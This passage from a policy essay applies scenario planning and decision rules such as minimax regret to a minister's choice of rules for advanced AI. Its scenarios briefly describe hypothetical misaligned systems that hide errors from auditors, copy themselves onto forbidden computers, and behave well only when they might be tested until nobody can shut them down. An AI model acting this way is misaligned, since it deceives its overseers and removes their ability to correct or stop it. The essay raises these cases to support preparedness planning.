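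A scenario that challenges its readers is harder to make plausible, since people most easily believe stories that match what they already think. Another check is Spaniol and Rowland's set of six yes-or-no questions for telling scenarios from other kinds of document, but a useless story could pass all six.

### Turning a claim into a set of scenarios

Suppose someone warns a government that a superintelligence could take over. As it stands, the warning gives nobody anything to do, so the author has to name a user and a decision. The user here is the technology minister of a country that is home to one of the world's leading AI companies. By the end of the year she must decide which rules will apply to the company's most capable systems for the next five years. She has three options:

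- Promote: the government helps businesses adopt AI quickly and relies on existing law.
- Resilience: the government allows rapid development but pays for backup systems, computer security, inspectors and emergency teams.
- Limit: the company may not train or use systems above a set level of ability until it can show that it can control them.

People around the world have already downloaded powerful AI models, and no law can recall them. The Government Office for Science also finds that, in most or all of its futures, AI will become more capable, a few companies will probably continue to lead the field, and organisations will adopt AI at uneven speeds because every future contains some barriers to adoption. These findings are forecasts and deserve less confidence than Wack's flood at Benares, but the minister can reasonably treat them as predetermined elements in all her scenarios.

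The two remaining critical uncertainties are whether AI research will speed up so much that AI far exceeds human ability within five years, and whether the systems will keep to the aims their makers intended. Two possible answers to each question give four scenarios.

Before writing them, the minister should mark the load-bearing assumptions in the original claim. It holds only if an AI becomes much more capable than the people overseeing it, pursues aims they did not intend, gains enough resources that they can't shut it down, and does all this before they can correct it. The claim doesn't depend on the company's name or the month of its breakthrough.

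Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out a five-step method for examining a plan in the same way. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable to some plausible event. For each of these, they choose signposts that would warn that the assumption is failing, shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it. RAND's summary of the book traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. The minister's Promote option assumes that the company will notice a dangerous fault in time to correct it. Inspectors could create a signpost by planting a fault and seeing whether the company finds it. Hiring more inspectors would be a shaping action, and rehearsing how to run hospitals without AI would be a hedging action.

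The four scenarios could then read as follows.

In the *slow diffusion* scenario, AI keeps improving, but hospitals, banks and ministries want years of evidence before they trust it with anything serious, and courts punish those that move too soon. The systems make mistakes, and people find most of them while the stakes are small. After five years, AI has made the country somewhat richer, and nobody has lost control of anything important.

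*Repeated failures.* Progress is just as slow, but the systems often pursue aims that their makers did not intend. One hides its errors from auditors, and another copies itself to computers it was told to leave alone. None is capable enough to resist for long, so people always regain control, though each failure costs money and some kill people.

In *Controlled boom*, AI systems take over most AI research and within three years far exceed the best human experts. They do what their makers ask. New medicines arrive quickly, many people lose their jobs, and the main political argument is about who gets the money.

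*Takeover.* Research accelerates in the same way, but the systems have aims nobody intended, and they behave well whenever someone might be testing them. Companies and governments come to depend on them for security, advice and production, because those that refuse fall behind. By the time people notice the problem, the systems control too much for anyone to switch them off.

The grid includes takeover only where AI progress is fast, so a minister worried about a gradual loss of control would need a fifth scenario.

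### Three policies in four futures

The minister can now estimate how well each policy would do in each scenario. The payoffs below are invented, and measure how much better or worse off the country would be in five years than it is today.

| Policy | Slow diffusion | Repeated failures | Controlled boom | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | 60 | −10 | 100 | −500 |
| Resilience | 55 | 40 | 85 | −480 |
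| Limit | 40 | 35 | 45 | −100 |

Limit has a large downside in the boom, because the company has to hold back systems that would have been safe. In the takeover scenario, it gives researchers time to find some of the faults, which avoids most of the loss. Resilience helps a great deal when systems fail repeatedly but does little against a superintelligence.

No policy is best in every column, so the minister needs a rule for choosing. One option is to calculate the regret of each policy in each scenario:

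regret = best payoff in that scenario − payoff of the policy chosen

In the boom, for example, Promote yields 100 and Limit yields 45, so the regret of choosing Limit is 55. The minister then finds the largest regret for each policy and chooses the policy with the smallest one. Shell's planners wanted a measure similar to regret from their phantom scenarios.

| Policy | Slow diffusion | Repeated failures | Controlled boom | Takeover | Largest regret |
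|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | 0 | 50 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Resilience | 5 | 0 | 15 | 380 | 380 |
| Limit | 20 | 5 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

By this rule, known as minimax regret, she should choose Limit.

The rule has an advantage over choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider a disaster in which every option does badly. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome will base the whole decision on that disaster, even if the choice makes almost no difference to it. Comparing regrets avoids this problem. If the country lost 500 points in a takeover under all three policies, the regrets in that column would all be zero, and the minister would choose Resilience based on the other three scenarios. So a writer who wants to influence her has to show both that the outcome would be terrible and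 that her choice could change it.

### Changing the answer by changing the scenarios

Suppose an adviser persuades the minister that takeover is too far-fetched to include. Without the takeover column, the largest regrets are 50 for Promote, 15 for Resilience and 55 for Limit, so she chooses Resilience.

Now suppose she keeps all four scenarios, and another adviser adds a fifth called *Lost lead*. In this story a hostile country ignores the danger, builds a powerful AI that it can control, and uses it to dominate everyone who held back. The payoffs are 0 for Promote, −10 for Resilience and −450 for Limit, so Limit's largest regret is now 450. The largest regrets for Promote and Resilience are still 400 and 380, so the answer is again Resilience. Deleting one story or adding another was enough to overturn the policy, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

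This weakness also appears outside this example. Britain has used the same rule, under the name "least worst regret", to decide how much electricity generating capacity to buy several years ahead. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that when the decision is a single quantity like this and the cost curves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), two scenarios always determine the answer. The others make no difference unless one of them becomes more extreme. Similarly, the minister could delete *Slow diffusion* and *Repeated failures* from her original table and still get Limit, with a largest regret of 55. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often make an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios instead.

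Adding an option can change the answer too, even if nobody would choose that option. In the table without takeover, Resilience wins. A company then proposes huge subsidies for AI, with payoffs of 20 under slow diffusion, −60 under repeated failures and 140 in the boom. The best payoff in the boom rises from 100 to 140, which adds 40 to every other policy's regret there. The largest regrets become 50 for Promote, 55 for Resilience, 95 for Limit and 100 for the subsidies. The minister rejects the subsidies but switches from Resilience to Promote, which may have been the company's aim. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game a planner's decision this way.

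### Where a probability comes in

Minimax regret gives a takeover the same influence whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. The minister therefore has to judge whether takeover is likely enough to include in the table, which is a judgement about probability even if she never writes down a number.

Suppose she does write one down. Let q be the probability of takeover, and let the other three scenarios share the rest equally. Across those three, Promote averages 50 points, Resilience 60 and Limit 40. Promote does worse than Resilience both there and in a takeover, so the choice is between the other two:

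expected payoff of Resilience = 60(1 − q) − 480q

expected payoff of Limit = 40(1 − q) − 100q

These are equal when 20(1 − q) = 380q, which gives q = 0.05. She should choose Resilience if q is below 5 per cent and Limit if it is above. So a minister who puts the chance of takeover at 1 per cent would reject the policy that the regret rule recommends.

She may not need a precise figure. Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise in which planners agree only on a range of probabilities, then choose the policy whose highest expected regret across that range is smallest. If her advisers can agree only that takeover has no more than a 10 per cent chance, the highest expected regret for Resilience is 0.1 × 380 + 0.9 × 15 = 51.5. For Limit it is 55, because the range includes the possibility that the boom is certain. She would therefore choose Resilience, as she would with any agreed ceiling below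 about 11 per cent.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Some readers may find 500 points absurdly low for the permanent loss of human control. If every payoff in the takeover column were a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and Limit would be the better choice even if the odds of a takeover were one in 1,900. A common argument holds that preparing too little for powerful AI is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any precaution. They also point out that the harms of excessive caution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

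Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that estimates made without scenarios give an incomplete picture of what could go wrong, and that scenarios without estimates are not enough to weigh real trade-offs. The minister's table supports the second point, because the two rules agree only if takeover is at least 5 per cent likely. The dispute between plausibility and probability then seems less important. Plausibility is enough for deciding which questions to ask, but judging a policy that would do real harm in likely futures requires some estimate of how likely the unlikely ones are.

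### Testing a plan until it breaks

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for people who cannot agree on a forecast. Analysts begin with a proposed plan, whereas planners usually begin by predicting the future and then choose the best plan for it. The analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the plan and test it again.

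For the minister's Resilience policy, two of the most important conditions are the probability of takeover and how much better Limit would do if takeover came. Call the second number D. It is 380 in the table, but nobody could know it with any confidence. With the other payoffs unchanged, Resilience does better than Limit as long as

q < 20 ÷ (20 + D)

The policy holds up to a 5 per cent chance of takeover if D is 380, up to 17 per cent if D is 100, and up to 50 per cent if D is 20. Two advisers who both put the chance of takeover at 10 per cent could therefore want opposite policies if one thinks limits would work and the other doubts it. They would do better to argue about inspections and enforcement than about the probability.

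The next step is to look for a more robust plan. Suppose the minister adopts Resilience now and also passes a law letting her impose the limits within days if certain warnings appear. This fourth policy, Prepare, has a small downside in ordinary times. It scores 53 under slow diffusion, 40 under repeated failures and 81 in the boom. In a takeover, it scores −150 if the warning comes in time, which makes its largest regret 50, slightly lower than Limit's 55. If the warning comes too late, Prepare does no better than Resilience, and its largest regret is 380.

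### Signposts and triggers

Preparing depends on choosing good signposts and deciding beforehand what to do when each one appears. A signpost tied to an action is called a trigger. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures' *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020) recommends continuous monitoring and trigger points that set contingency plans in motion.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments whose plans assume powerful AI is a long way off should revise that assumption if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

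It is harder than it looks to tell whether the second trigger has been met. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. In the simplest model, AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, so research goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. A speed-up of 1.1 would then mean that AI does 9 per cent of the work, and a speed-up of 2.9 would mean 66 per cent. Real research is messier, but even in this model one official could say that the company was far from the trigger and another that it had passed it.

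Both triggers measure only speed, as AI 2027's dated figures do, so they would look the same in *Controlled boom* and *Takeover*. To tell these scenarios apart, the minister needs evidence about the systems' aims, such as how often a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI has crossed them. The indicators should therefore prompt a reassessment, and the response should depend on the circumstances. Reassessing first is sensible for disruptive measures that are hard to undo. But if the dangerous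 stage lasts six weeks, a committee that reassesses every quarter could miss it. The minister could make less disruptive, reversible steps automatic, such as a one-week pause in training, and use the week to decide on the more disruptive ones.

They would also choose a trigger to suit each type of policy. Security measures should depend on what an AI can demonstrably do, and should take effect before any company releases it. Help for displaced workers can begin once the effects on jobs are visible, provided the government has set up the schemes beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

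### What would a government need to be able to do?

A trigger achieves little if nobody can carry out the response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposed that governments use many scenarios to work out what they would need to be able to do, without first ranking the scenarios by likelihood. Britain's experience with pandemics shows why this might help. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that, like Covid-19, could be spread by people without symptoms.

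Under the proposal, planners first build a library of scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Within each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They then list actions a government might need to take, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model. For each scenario, they judge whether each action is needed, whether it has a substitute, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it might do to others. Finally, they apply a decision rule, such as favouring actions that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or those that have no substitute in the worst ones.

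In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list. Getting institutions to work together quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that held up in a full study, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But under the rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, getting institutions to work together quickly scored almost zero, and cutting off a deployed AI system ranked highest. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which could be substituted, so a government that had built half of them might be hardly better off than one that had built none.

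The results are very preliminary, since the team supplied the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights, the same problem that Anderson and Zachary found with regret. In an American example they cite, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own library is skewed towards severe scenarios, because when several fitted the same combination they kept the most severe. All of their scenarios could occur in at least two of the Government Office for Science's five futures, and they conclude that preparing for them is "no-regret" by the government's own standards. But only 14 per cent could occur in "Slow Burn", and an official who expects that future would regret paying for most of the list. They judge "no-regret" by how often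 a capability helps, without considering what it costs to build.

The method also doesn't cover when to act, a limitation that Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. It would complement the minister's triggers well, because she could use the triggers to decide when to impose limits and the list to identify which powers and staff she must already have by then.

### Resilience, and the case of a fast takeover

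Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should put resilience first. They argue that because nobody knows how AI will develop, governments should prefer policies that would help in many possible futures. These include better technical expertise in government, systems for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They also want many separate defences, so that society does not depend on any one of them. For example, email providers can block fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them, whereas a safeguard inside one model fails as soon as a criminal switches to another.

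They are wary of policies that confine powerful AI to a few approved organisations. Such rules are hard to enforce, and they leave fewer people able to study AI systems or build defences against them. They also create single points of failure, since a fault in one approved system could affect everyone who relies on it. These problems would be a reason to lower the payoffs for Limit in every column of the minister's table, including takeover.

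The main objection is that resilience takes time. People have to suffer a failure, notice it, repair the damage and learn from it before the next one arrives. In *Repeated failures* they have time to do this, and Resilience is the best of the original three policies. In a fast takeover they may be unable to recover from the first serious failure, and a superintelligence might defeat many separate defences at once. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this objection some tentative support. They judged that governments could improvise much of their response to biological and cyber attacks using existing institutions, but far less of their response to a loss of control. Sarma and colleagues, who also favour preparations that help in many futures, concede that many of these would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

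The choice between Prepare and Limit depends heavily on how fast a takeover would unfold. If the minister puts the chance of takeover at 10 per cent, Prepare has a higher expected payoff than Limit only if the warning would come in time in at least about two cases out of three. If she puts the chance at 20 per cent, it would have to come in time in more than 14 cases out of 15. Someone who expects takeover to unfold over years could easily believe the warning would come in time that often, but someone who expects it to take weeks should not.

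Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that takeover within weeks is not realistic, because people would not hand over so much power so quickly. If they are wrong, the best argument for resilience does not apply to the case the minister fears most, but if they are right, limits would make her country give up a great deal for very little. Under either view, she can at least begin with measures that would be ready soon. Replacing every hospital's computer systems could take a decade, but Mengesha and colleagues recommend a quicker step, which is to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check that it already has working contacts at the AI companies. This would cost almost nothing and could be finished before she has chosen among her policies.
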